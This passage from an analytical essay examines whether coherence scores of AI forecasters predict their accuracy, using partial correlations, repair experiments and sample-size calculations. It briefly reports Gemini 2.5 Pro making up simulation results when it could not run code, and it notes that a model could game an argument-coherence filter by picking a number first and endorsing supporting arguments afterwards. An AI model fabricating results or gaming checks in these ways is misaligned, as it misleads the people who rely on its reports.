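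Still, a rank correlation of 0.68 leaves a lot unexplained, and on some questions stronger models forecast worse. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked for forecasts of quantities, such as the size of a civilization's treasury, instead of yes-or-no answers, and scored them with a rule that in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. Stronger models did better 30 turns ahead (rank correlation 0.67) but worse 210 turns ahead (−0.42). Negative correlations also appeared in real data, including Covid-19 cases in 60 countries (−0.54) and American house prices before the 2008 crash (−0.67).

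Merrill and colleagues attribute this to growth that accelerates and then stops. Stronger models are better at spotting an exponential trend and extend it more aggressively, so they overshoot further when it ends. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, noted that a currency reform could stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high. Forecasts with this kind of error can still be coherent. A forecaster that expects an epidemic to keep growing can give compatible probabilities for 10,000, 100,000 and a million cases. If a coherence score measured only what general benchmarks measure, it would favour the wrong forecasters on such questions.

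Accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the model's own ability. In the autumn of 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in *How well can large language models predict the future?* why the older GPT-4.5 led newer models on ForecastBench's market questions. The prompts included current prediction market prices, which GPT-4.5 largely copied, and its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Copying may well improve coherence too, since traders profit by removing contradictions between prices. If some forecasters in a group copy prices and others don't, coherence and accuracy could therefore be correlated for reasons unrelated to general capability or forecasting skill.

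General benchmarks also test only the language model within a forecaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the leading system on ForecastBench in July 2026, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models. No published capability index covers such a system.

### Holding an exam score fixed

Paleka and colleagues make one comparison to show how much of their correlation general capability might explain. They correlated each forecaster's error rate on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, with its Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. Their combined coherence scores correlated more strongly with the Brier scores in every case, though only slightly more for the arbitrage score on market questions (0.62).

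This comparison does not reveal how much a coherence score adds for someone who already knows the exam result. The partial correlation does. It is the correlation that remains between two measures after removing from each whatever a third measure can predict with a straight line. For the coherence score C, the Brier score B and the MMLU error rate M, the formula is

r(C,B | M) = [r(C,B) − r(C,M) · r(B,M)] / √[(1 − r(C,M)²) · (1 − r(B,M)²)]

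The paper gives r(C,B) and r(B,M) but not r(C,M), the correlation between coherence and exam results, so we have to try different values for it. For the frequentist score on market questions, r(C,B) is 0.85 and r(B,M) is 0.55. If r(C,M) is 0.5, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.575 and the denominator is √(0.75 × 0.6975) ≈ 0.723, which gives a partial correlation of about 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for all four combined scores.

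| Combined coherence score | Correlation with Brier score | Left over if r(C,M) = 0.5 | Left over if r(C,M) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market questions, frequentist | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Market questions, arbitrage | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| News questions, frequentist | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| News questions, arbitrage | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The values in two of the rows rise as the overlap between coherence and MMLU grows, because MMLU predicts the Brier score much less well than coherence does. If the two measures largely overlap and coherence still predicts far better, its advantage must come from the small part they do not share.

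MMLU scores can't fully explain the correlation between coherence and accuracy in any of the four rows. If coherence were related to accuracy only through MMLU, r(C,B) would equal the product of r(C,M) and r(B,M). Neither factor can exceed 1, so the product could be at most 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions, and all four observed values of r(C,B) are higher. But the estimates are very uncertain. With 14 forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.80 runs from about 0.4 to 0.94, and with 12 forecasters, the interval for the 0.37 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8.

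A larger problem is that MMLU is a poor measure of general capability, which makes coherence look like a better predictor than it is. By 2024 several of the best models scored just under 90% on the full exam, so their scores barely distinguished them. Paleka and colleagues also used the closest MMLU result they could find for each forecaster, so two forecasters using the same model probably got the same score even if one wrote out its reasoning and the other answered immediately.

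Suppose the coherence score and the Brier score are linked only through a true general capability that nobody observes, and that this capability correlates at 0.92 with each of them. The two scores will then correlate at 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85, as they do on the market questions. Suppose also that the MMLU error rate is a noisy measure of that capability, with a correlation of 0.6. It will then correlate with the Brier score at 0.92 × 0.6 ≈ 0.55, again as observed, and with the coherence score at 0.55 too. Holding MMLU fixed leaves a partial correlation of 0.78 between the two scores, almost the same as the first figure in the table, even though holding the true capability fixed would leave zero.

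A better index of general capability could change the results a great deal. If a broad index correlated at 0.68 with these forecasters' Brier scores, as on ForecastBench, and at 0.8 with their coherence scores, the partial correlations for the two coherence scores would be 0.70 and 0.17 on market questions, and 0.26 and −0.12 on news questions. Almost all the evidence for coherence would then come from the first row of the table. These figures only illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the choice of index, because the 0.68 comes from other models and other questions.

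### Comparisons that capability does not explain

The best single piece of evidence against the capability explanation is that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models in the stock-return study, even though at least seven newer models in the study, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would almost certainly rank above it on any broad index of capability. Its first place is unlikely to be luck, because Andrews and Sarkar had noticed its unusual coherence in early tests on other data and made it their main model for that reason.

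If GPT-OSS-120B is first for coherence and eighth for capability, general capability can't explain the whole rank correlation of 0.9143 between coherence and accuracy in this sample. To do so, the rank correlations of capability with coherence and with accuracy would have to multiply to 0.9143, so each would have to be at least that high. But with GPT-OSS-120B in those positions, the rank correlation between capability and coherence cannot exceed 0.90, even if the other 14 models come in exactly the same order on both. GPT-OSS-120B also ranked seventh or better for accuracy, so it probably forecast better than its general capability would suggest, as one would expect if coherence helps predict accuracy independently of capability.

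This argument depends heavily on one model and on an unusual kind of question. A forecaster can do well on next-day stock returns by using base rates carefully, and GPT-OSS-120B may have been good at that. General capability could still explain most of the correlation among the other models.

A coherence score also depends on the prompt, which no benchmark of the underlying model could capture. When Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to GPT-OSS-120B's prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", most of them made the model less coherent. The most harmful was a guess of "around 70%" from a requester who admitted knowing little about forecasting. In the worst cases, incoherence rose about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar report no Brier scores for the altered prompts, so their results do not show whether accuracy also fell.

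In other comparisons, coherence varied widely among models of similar ability. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 small models on decisions about a given text, not forecasts. The models gave probabilities for fixed sets of answers, such as which team should handle a customer's request. Among the 14 models of one type, accuracy ranged only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence scores ranged from 64 to 84 out of 100 (higher is better). A dummy model that gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than any real model, but only 39.8% of its answers were correct.

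The most direct way to remove differences in capability is to compare a model with itself. Potash did this and found that all seven models made larger errors on the problems where they were less coherent, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Errors were 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on problems with a large gap between the two sides of the equation as on problems with almost no gap.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, as Potash points out. If the direct answer and the one implied by the other probabilities are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth. Difficulty may explain much of the rest, because hard problems make a model both less coherent and less accurate. Difficulty can therefore confound comparisons within a model, as capability does between models. The result is useful for deciding which of a forecaster's answers to distrust, but it doesn't show that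 a more coherent forecaster is more accurate than an equally capable one.

The Martingale Score study by He and colleagues came closer to the right test because it held the model fixed, but the link it found may result from the instruction meant to damage the models' reasoning.

A direct test would calculate the partial correlation between coherence and Brier scores on real forecasting questions, controlling for a current index of general capability. Nobody seems to have published one, though much of the data already exists. Epoch AI publishes index values for many models, and Andrews and Sarkar have coherence and Brier scores for 15. With only 15 models, the partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. With 30 models, about as many as Lee and colleagues matched to ForecastBench, the threshold would be 0.37.

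### Coherence and accuracy in people

Researchers who study human forecasters can test the same people on coherence, other abilities and forecasting. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) did this in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. They measured coherence with a questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale, which tests how well people apply the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and giving an event more time to happen can't make it less likely.

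Ho and colleagues gave the questionnaire to participants in three forecasting tournaments that paid for accuracy, one of them on a public forecasting website. In all three, people with higher scores forecast more accurately. Their scores also explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other personal trait or demographic characteristic the researchers measured.

That is better evidence than exists for models, because coherence was compared with other measures taken from the same people. But general ability matters for people too. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) compared traits measured before a geopolitical tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The Coherence Forecasting Scale is itself a reasoning test, and it may predict accuracy better than the other measures because it tests the same general ability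 with questions closer to forecasting. Short ability tests can also predict accuracy very well. The one-hour *Forecasting Proficiency Test* explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87.

Another kind of evidence comes from combining forecasts with a coherence-weighted average, which gives more weight to people whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose a coherent judge gives an event 80% and an incoherent one gives it 40%. The simple average is 60%, but giving the coherent judge three times the weight raises it to 70%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09. FutureSearch cites earlier research in which weighting by coherence beat a simple average by as much as 30%. Ho (2020) reported in a research poster that weights from the coherence scale made combined forecasts on the website Good Judgment Open more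 accurate.

Weighting can only help in this way if the more coherent people in the crowd tend to be more accurate. It would help whether they are more accurate because they are coherent or because they are clever, so the gains are not evidence against the capability explanation. Even if that explanation is true, the gains show that coherence can be worth measuring when no better measure of ability is available, though general benchmark scores are usually public for AI models.

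Older studies of people mostly found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, perhaps partly because of poor measurement. One study scored accuracy by squared errors, which can't cancel out, but let coherence errors in opposite directions cancel. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 110% on one question and 90% on the next would have looked perfectly coherent. Later studies with better measures found clearer correlations. Averaging signed deviations would cause the same problem when scoring models, because it would miss most of the noise that coherence checks are good at detecting.

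The human results apply only partly to AI forecasters. They support the idea that inconsistent probabilities are a sign of careless or noisy judgement, which also makes forecasts less accurate. But a person who does badly on the Coherence Forecasting Scale may not understand the rules of probability, while a language model usually does. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 stock-return events in a single query, its contradictions almost disappeared. It contradicts itself in separate queries because it can't see its other answers. A questionnaire completed in one sitting would miss these contradictions, so a model could do very well on the human scale and still contradict itself when asked questions separately.

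General ability probably also varies much more among the models in these studies than among people who volunteer for a forecasting tournament. Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude Opus 5 differ in size, training and cost in ways that have no human equivalent. Capability alone could therefore more easily produce a correlation among models. A tournament can also recruit hundreds of people who form their judgements separately, whereas a study of models has perhaps 15, most of them from a few companies with similar methods and training data.

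Developers can also train a model to be coherent by rewarding it for answers that agree with one another. People seldom practise for a coherence test, so their scores reflect how they normally think. A model trained on the checks may score higher without gaining the better judgement that usually accompanies coherence in people.

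## What happens to accuracy when coherence is raised

A correlation between coherence and accuracy does not show whether raising coherence would improve accuracy. Contradictions themselves add little error, so a developer could remove them and leave most of the error in place. Researchers have raised coherence in several ways and measured accuracy again. Methods that brought in more evidence or averaged out noise usually improved both scores, but those that only made the forecasts consistent with each other did little for accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

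### Forecasting with the bettor's prices

The arbitrage score of Paleka and colleagues already contains a recipe for repair. A bettor who exploits contradictory forecasts moves the prices to new values, and the new prices are coherent. The researchers built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that returns the bettor's price in place of the original forecast. It works as follows:

1. It asks an ordinary forecaster the question.
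2. It writes a related question, such as the negation, and asks the forecaster that in a separate query.
3. It calculates the prices to which the bettor would move the two forecasts.
4. It returns the new price for the original question, or carries that price into the next check.

For negations and paraphrases, the system computes the new forecast by averaging the answers' log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Suppose the forecaster gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation. The second answer implies 50% for the event, and averaging the log-odds of 70% and 50% gives about 60%. If the forecaster then gives 80% to a paraphrase, the system gives the 60% double weight because that figure already combines two answers, and the result is about 68%.

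The revised forecasts can still contradict one another. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system uses the first two answers to revise the first forecast to about 55%, and the last two to revise the second to about 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore ran the system on its own output, up to four times. Doing this for all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question in the first round and millions by the fourth, and would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. They tried only the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks.

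The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions after four rounds. The three middle columns are average arbitrage scores, and lower is better in every column.

| Version | Negation check | Conditional check | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecaster | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Repaired on negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Repaired on paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
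| Repaired on both | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Repaired on expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repairing the negations made the forecaster nine times more coherent on negations but twice as incoherent on the conditional check, and its Brier score got worse. Ranking the five versions by the negation check alone would have roughly reversed their order of accuracy, since the check had a rank correlation of −0.7 with the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repairing one check did not reliably improve the other checks or accuracy.

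The combined score tracked accuracy much better, with a rank correlation of 0.9 with the Brier score across the five versions. All five use the same language model, so differences in general capability cannot explain the correlation. But five versions of one forecaster, tested on the same questions, are weak evidence, and two of the gaps in Brier score are only 0.001 or 0.002.

The versions that improved may have done so for reasons unrelated to coherence. Repairing on paraphrases averages several answers to the same question, which normally reduces noise. Repairing on expected evidence makes the forecaster consider how a second event would change its answer. Paleka and colleagues had predicted that the second method would help generally, but they did not consider the results clear support.

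### Reconciling forecasts with and without their reasoning

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment that separates these influences. For each ForecastBench question their GPT-5.1 forecaster answered, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions. These included the original question's negation, rival outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next, such as winning an election by at least 5% of the vote and by at least 1%. The forecaster answered these too, giving groups of about seven questions on average.

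A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read each group's questions, probabilities and written reasoning, and produced a revised probability for each question. Yuan and colleagues trained this reconciler on questions that resolved before March 2026. The training gave about equal weight to penalties for the Brier score on the original questions, the contradictions within each group, and the distance from the initial forecasts. The researchers tested the reconciler on 1,587 questions published between 10 May and 5 July 2026.

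They also tried nine alternatives. The table shows how each changed the Brier score and two kinds of contradiction, compared with the original forecasts. The first kind is among probabilities that should add up to 100%, and the second is among the probabilities of events that imply one another.

| Method | Brier score | Sums that should be 100% | Implied events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
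| Same, without the training penalty on contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, reading ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 reading the same material | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained reconciler without the written reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
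| Shrinking forecasts towards the group average | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Pushing forecasts towards 0% and 100% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two methods reached perfect coherence, with opposite effects on accuracy. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.147, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the numbers itself worsened it to 0.158. A coherence score based on these rules would be the same for both sets of forecasts, although their Brier scores differ by more than half the gap between the best model and superforecasters in October 2025.

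The penalty on contradictions made the reconciler's forecasts more coherent but not more accurate. The Brier score improved by 9.3% with the penalty and 9.7% without it, a difference well within chance. A reconciler that saw only the questions and probabilities, without the written reasoning, removed nearly as many contradictions as the full version but gained less than a third as much accuracy.

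One of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows why. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right, and changing it to 45% makes it less accurate. We can't tell these cases apart from the probabilities alone, but the forecaster's reasoning might help, for example if one forecast rests on recent polls and the other on an old article.

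The results also show why simple repairs of negations gain so little. The GPT-5.1 forecaster had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and a worse score of 0.176 on their negations, for an average of 0.164. Its contradictions on negations account for about 0.012 of that average (the e²/4 from the earlier formula), so replacing each pair of forecasts with its midpoint would give a score of about 0.152 on both kinds of question. This would greatly improve the score on negations but not on the original questions, which are the ones researchers usually grade. If GPT-4o-mini is also worse at negations, that could explain why ArbitrageForecaster's negation repair harmed its accuracy.

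Averaging ten runs is a useful comparison because it does not use the rules of probability. It still reduced the squared contradiction on negations by 76% and among rival outcomes by 21%. Averaging ten independent runs removes 90% of random variation, so about 85% of the contradiction on negations was random, but only about a quarter of the contradiction among rival outcomes was. The rest of the contradiction among rival outcomes came from stable errors in how the forecaster divided probability among them.

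Reducing random variation improves both scores, which is probably one reason they correlate across forecasters. The correlation weakens when a method targets coherence directly. Across the original forecasts and the ten methods in the table, the rank correlation between the Brier score and the first kind of contradiction is about 0.2, but it is about 0.8 without the two methods that satisfy every rule exactly.

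### Repairs that use judgement

FutureSearch's coherence score is the average change a reviewing model makes when it revises the forecasts, and that model also uses more than the numbers. FutureSearch graded the original and revised forecasts against the same outcomes. The revised forecasts were more accurate for all nine research agents, with Brier scores 0.0003 to 0.0031 lower, and four of the gains were statistically significant.

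| Forecaster | Improvement in Brier score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, run with OpenAI's own agent software | 0.0017 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, run with Anthropic's own agent software | 0.0014 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0003 | No |

The other three gains fall between those in the last two rows. All these gains are small, but 0.003 is about the difference between second and fourth place in FutureSearch's comparison. The forecasts that the reviewing model changed improved by 0.0048 on average.

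The forecasters that needed the most revision also gained the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch reasonably infers that the score measures how much accuracy a repair can recover, but the relationship depends on the reviewing model. If the reviewer makes good changes, forecasters whose answers it changes more will gain more. A poor reviewer could produce the opposite pattern, as GPT-5.1 did when Yuan and colleagues told it to reconcile the numbers without reading the reasoning. The gains could also come partly from the reviewing model being a better forecaster than the weaker agents.

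Repairing the forecasts should also make the score less useful for ranking forecasters. If the reviewing model examined its own revised forecasts, it would presumably change few of them, so all nine forecasters would score close to zero. The repair moved Sonnet 5's accuracy only a small part of the way towards Opus 5's, so most of the difference between them would remain, but the scores would no longer reflect it.

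Another approach is to discard incoherent forecasts instead of changing them. *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) tests a different kind of coherence, which is whether a forecast agrees with the forecaster's own opinions about the arguments for and against the event. In one example, a forecaster rejects the argument for the event and accepts the argument against it. The paper's formula starts from a neutral 0.5 and uses these opinions to calculate a strength between 0 and 1. Here the strength is 0.125, so a coherent forecast would be below 50%. The forecaster says 85%, so the method removes the forecast.

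Filtering of this kind consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models. But filtering only selects among existing forecasts, so the improvement shows that forecasts that contradict the forecaster's reasoning tend to be worse, not that a forecaster would improve by making its reasoning match its numbers. A language model could pass the filter by choosing a probability first and then endorsing the arguments that support it.

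### Changing how the questions are asked

Coherence also changes when the model stays the same and only the prompt differs. Besides the single query that nearly removed GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions and the irrelevant remarks that made them up to ten times worse, Andrews and Sarkar tried changes whose effects are harder to predict:

- Listing how often past returns fell into each range made the forecasts more coherent.
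- Telling the model to count those frequencies itself, and then adjust them, made the forecasts much less coherent.
- Asking about an event and its negation together helped, but pairing events that merely overlapped or excluded each other made things worse.
- Naming the company, or adding a news headline about it, made the forecasts less coherent.

Adding a headline gives the forecaster more information, which should, if anything, improve its accuracy. If it does, coherence and accuracy would move in opposite directions, but this is untested because there are no Brier scores for these prompts. The contradictions themselves would have little effect on accuracy, since even a tenfold rise in the arbitrage profit, to about 0.02, would normally add only about 0.0004 to the Brier score.

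*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models are also more coherent on ForecastBench questions when they can see their earlier answers. It tested three models on 30 groups of related questions each. When the models answered in separate chats, a bettor could exploit contradictions in more than half of the groups in almost every comparison. When they answered within one dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of the groups and Gemma 4 31B in one group.

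Filbry and colleagues then measured accuracy in an invented world of eight protein classes, where the model was given the rules and experimental results. The correct probability of each class followed from Bayes' rule. In the hard version, no simple formula gave the answer, so the model had to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code it made up simulation results, and its probabilities were far from correct. When it could run Python, it came close to the correct probabilities and identified the proteins as well as an ideal reasoner. Accuracy in this test depended on being able to run code, while coherence on the ForecastBench questions had depended on whether the model could see its earlier answers. The two tests used different problems, but they show that a developer can improve one of these abilities without the other.

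Some contradictions arise from the way language models learn, as Dragonevskiy shows. Suppose half the writers in the training text assert a claim, the other half deny it, and a writer's style identifies their group 60% of the time. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a 60% probability when someone asks in the first group's style and 40% when someone asks in the second's. A bettor could then buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model at 40 cents and sell it back at 60. More training text would not remove the contradiction, because the model is correctly imitating its sources. A developer could remove it by making the model answer 50% in both styles, but that would add no information about whether the claim is true.

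In other cases, contradictions account for most of the error, and removing them improves accuracy substantially. When Chen and Li nearly halved the contradictions of one version of Qwen3.5-4B by reversing the order of "yes" and "no" along with their labels, its Brier score fell by about 0.10, roughly what one would expect from the reduction in contradictions alone.

Their tests of the decision service Jev were less encouraging. They used its yes-or-no and multiple-choice probabilities to decide whether to answer each question or abstain. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for abstaining. The average penalty per question was 0.097 with the yes-or-no form, 0.171 with the multiple-choice form, and 0.099 with the average of the two probabilities. Averaging made the two forms agree and did much better than choosing one at random, but it did slightly worse than the yes-or-no form alone.

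### Training a model on its coherence score

Andrews proposes training models with a penalty on the guaranteed profit, but only as a supplement to other training signals. Andrews and Sarkar suggest basing the reward on a group of answers, so that the model learns to reason about related events before it answers.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training a model against a bettor made it more coherent, cutting the profit available from negations by a factor of about 100, but half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. When Dragonevskiy added a term that rewards calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the training met every goal set in advance. Coherence also improved, though not completely, on a wording of negation that the training had not included. The model did no worse on its other tasks, but it made as many factual errors as before.

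Rewarding accuracy seems to improve coherence as a side effect. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Its forecasts became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, which the training did not target. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues' reconciler still removed about half of the contradictions when it was trained without a penalty on them.

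These experiments suggest that a forecaster that becomes more accurate will usually become more coherent, but making a forecaster more coherent often does not make it more accurate. Optimizing the score is therefore risky. Paleka and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. A low coherence score can be a sign of low noise and careful judgement before anyone optimizes it, but after training or repair it may show only that the developer has removed the contradictions.

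Paleka and colleagues reply that a broad set of checks is difficult to satisfy without a consistent view of the world. They suggest drawing checks at random for each question, or having a second model look for the ones the forecaster is most likely to fail. Their results give their reply some support. After they repaired the negations, the negation score was badly misleading, but the combined score still ranked the versions almost correctly.

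But their repair targeted at most two of the ten checks. A developer who trained on all ten might improve the combined score just as misleadingly. Leaving some checks out of training is not a complete safeguard either. In Dragonevskiy's first experiment, coherence also improved on a more complex pattern that was not used in training. This happened in every run, including those in which the answers had become uninformative.

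Broad checks make crude shortcuts harder, but they can't rule out a consistent but mistaken view of the world, like that of the forecaster that wrongly expects a ceasefire to hold. Repair also makes forecasting services harder to compare. If one company removes contradictions before it delivers its forecasts and another does not, the first will have a better coherence score even if the second is more accurate. A fair comparison would need both companies' forecasts from before any repair.

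## Telling apart forecasters of similar accuracy

Buyers mostly need help choosing between forecasters with almost the same Brier score. Accuracy often can't show which of them is better, because luck with the outcomes can easily outweigh a small difference in skill. Coherence scores don't depend on outcomes, so they distinguish between similar forecasters more often, but there is much less evidence that they rank the better one higher.

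### How many questions accuracy needs

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster gives it 60% while another gives it 75%. The 60% forecast is better, but if the event happens, its squared error is 0.16 and the other's is 0.0625, so it scores worse by about 0.10. If the event does not happen, it scores better by about 0.20. A single outcome therefore changes the difference between their scores by 0.30, while the average scores of leading forecasters often differ by 0.01 or less.

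Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, work out how many questions it takes to overcome this noise. They compare a forecaster with a market price, but the formula holds for any two forecasts. If the forecasts are p₁ and p₂ and the true chance is q, the difference between their squared errors has variance

4q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₂)²

If events are evenly balanced and the two forecasters' predictions typically differ by 15 points, a tester needs about 0.139/g² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of g in Brier score. That is about 350 questions for a gap of 0.02, 1,400 for 0.01 and 5,600 for 0.005.

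The number of questions needed depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. In one comparison on 1,810 questions, FutureSearch found that its system led the best single-model agent by 0.010, with a confidence interval of about ±0.003. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing this one to ±0.001 would take nine times as many, or about 16,000. Metaculus has scored only about 12,000 questions in its whole history. At roughly a dollar per forecast, 16,000 questions would cost $16,000 for each forecaster, or nearly $50,000 with the newest models, which cost more than $3 per forecast.

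Even 16,000 questions is an optimistic estimate, because the ±0.003 interval implies that the two systems usually gave similar forecasts. Systems built on different models can disagree much more. Liptay and colleagues compared agents on 1,417 questions and found that the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 beat the one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.012, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.021. That interval is about three times as wide as the ±0.003 one, and narrowing it to ±0.001 would take nearly 130,000 questions.

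All these intervals are already narrower because of pairing, which means comparing two forecasters question by question. Forecasters tend to do badly on the same questions. In tests by Li and colleagues, the squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62 on questions that resolved after the training cutoff. Subtracting one forecaster's error from the other's on each question removes much of this shared difficulty. On FutureSearch's current leaderboard, for example, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.120 (interval 0.113 to 0.128) and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.132 (0.125 to 0.139). The intervals overlap, but the paired difference of 0.011 is clearly significant.

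Pairing doesn't help enough when two forecasters are almost equally accurate. On about 1,900 questions, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, a gap that FutureSearch expects would remain a statistical tie on a set several times larger. The leaderboard has since grown to 2,386 questions, and accuracy now separates 29 of its 36 pairs of forecasters. But it separates only four of the ten pairs among those in third to seventh place.

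A small gap can also come from a few questions. Li and colleagues found that the older Claude Opus 4.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.009 over about 1,500 questions. About a third of that gap came from 34 geopolitics questions, on which the two models scored 0.102 and 0.229. FutureSearch saw something similar when it ran Opus 4.8 at maximum effort in both its own agent software and Anthropic's. The version in Anthropic's software did better on 51% of the questions but was 0.007 worse on average because its bad misses were larger.

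### Precision and validity

Both of the main 2026 studies counted how many pairs of forecasters each measure could separate statistically.

| Study | Pairs | Separated by coherence score | Separated by Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, nine research agents | 36 | 26 | 22 |
| Andrews and Sarkar, 15 models on stock returns | 105 | 101 | 32 |

The large difference in the study by Andrews and Sarkar is partly due to its design. Each model made 1,400 forecasts, but one stock return settles all 14 events for that stock and day. The Brier scores therefore rest on only 100 returns from 50 dates, and stocks often move together on the same date. With more trading days, accuracy would distinguish more pairs of models.

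A measure that separates many pairs of forecasters is precise, but it is valid only if it puts the more accurate forecaster first. For example, the average length of a forecaster's written reasoning would be very stable over 1,400 answers and might separate nearly every pair, but nobody would expect it to predict accuracy.

The advantage of coherence scores is also smaller among mid-ranked forecasters. In FutureSearch's study, both the coherence score and the Brier score separated Opus 5, the best forecaster, from the other eight. The coherence score also separated Claude Sonnet 5, the worst, from all the others, but the Brier score did not separate it from the next worst. Among the 21 pairs that include neither model, the coherence score separated 11 and the Brier score at least 8.

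Neither study reports how often the two measures rank a pair of forecasters in opposite orders, but the rank correlations allow a good estimate. In FutureSearch's study, the same forecasters come first and last on both measures. If there are no ties, the correlation of 0.85 means that five or six of the 21 pairs among the other forecasters are reversed, compared with the 10 or 11 expected by chance. For Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the correlation of 0.9143 means that about 8 to 16 of the 105 pairs are reversed.

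These reversals may not be errors in the coherence score. Brier scores could not reliably order up to 13 of FutureSearch's 21 middle pairs, so all of the reversals could be among those pairs, and the Brier score might be the one that is wrong. FutureSearch argues that an exact match is therefore the wrong test, and that the groups each measure can clearly separate do agree. That is a fair defence, but it means we can check the coherence score only on pairs that accuracy has already separated, where we don't need the coherence score.

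A better test would take many pairs of forecasters with nearly equal Brier scores, calculate their coherence scores on one set of questions, and check which forecaster in each pair did better on a later set. The later set could not reliably show which forecaster in any one pair is better, but if coherence scores are useful, the forecaster with the better one should win clearly more than half the time over many pairs. If some forecasters appear in several pairs, the test would provide less evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

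### What the headline correlations allow

Fisher's method gives a rough idea of how uncertain the two rank correlations, 0.85 and 0.9143, are. It converts a correlation r into

z = ½ · log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent forecasters. For 0.85 and nine forecasters, z is 1.256 and its standard error is 0.408. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a range from about 0.43 to 0.97. For 0.9143 and 15 models, the range is about 0.76 to 0.97. A common correction for rank correlations lowers the bottom of these ranges to the 0.3 and 0.7 given earlier.

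Even if we knew the exact correlation, we could not tell whether coherence can rank forecasters of similar accuracy. If both measures picked the same best and worst of nine forecasters, but the coherence score ordered the other seven at random, the rank correlation would still average 0.53 and would reach 0.85 or more about one time in twenty. The correlation among FutureSearch's middle seven is 0.68, but Fisher's 95% range runs from −0.15 to 0.95, so the evidence only slightly favours some real ordering among them.

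If coherence and accuracy sorted the 15 models in the stock-return study into the same three groups of five (good, middling and poor) but ordered them randomly within each group, the rank correlation would average 0.89. That is only a little below the 0.9143 that Andrews and Sarkar found, so their result is compatible with a coherence score that can identify poor models but cannot help choose among good ones. Calculating the correlation for only the most accurate half of the models would be a simple check, though with seven or eight models it could detect only a strong link.

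### When nearly every forecaster passes

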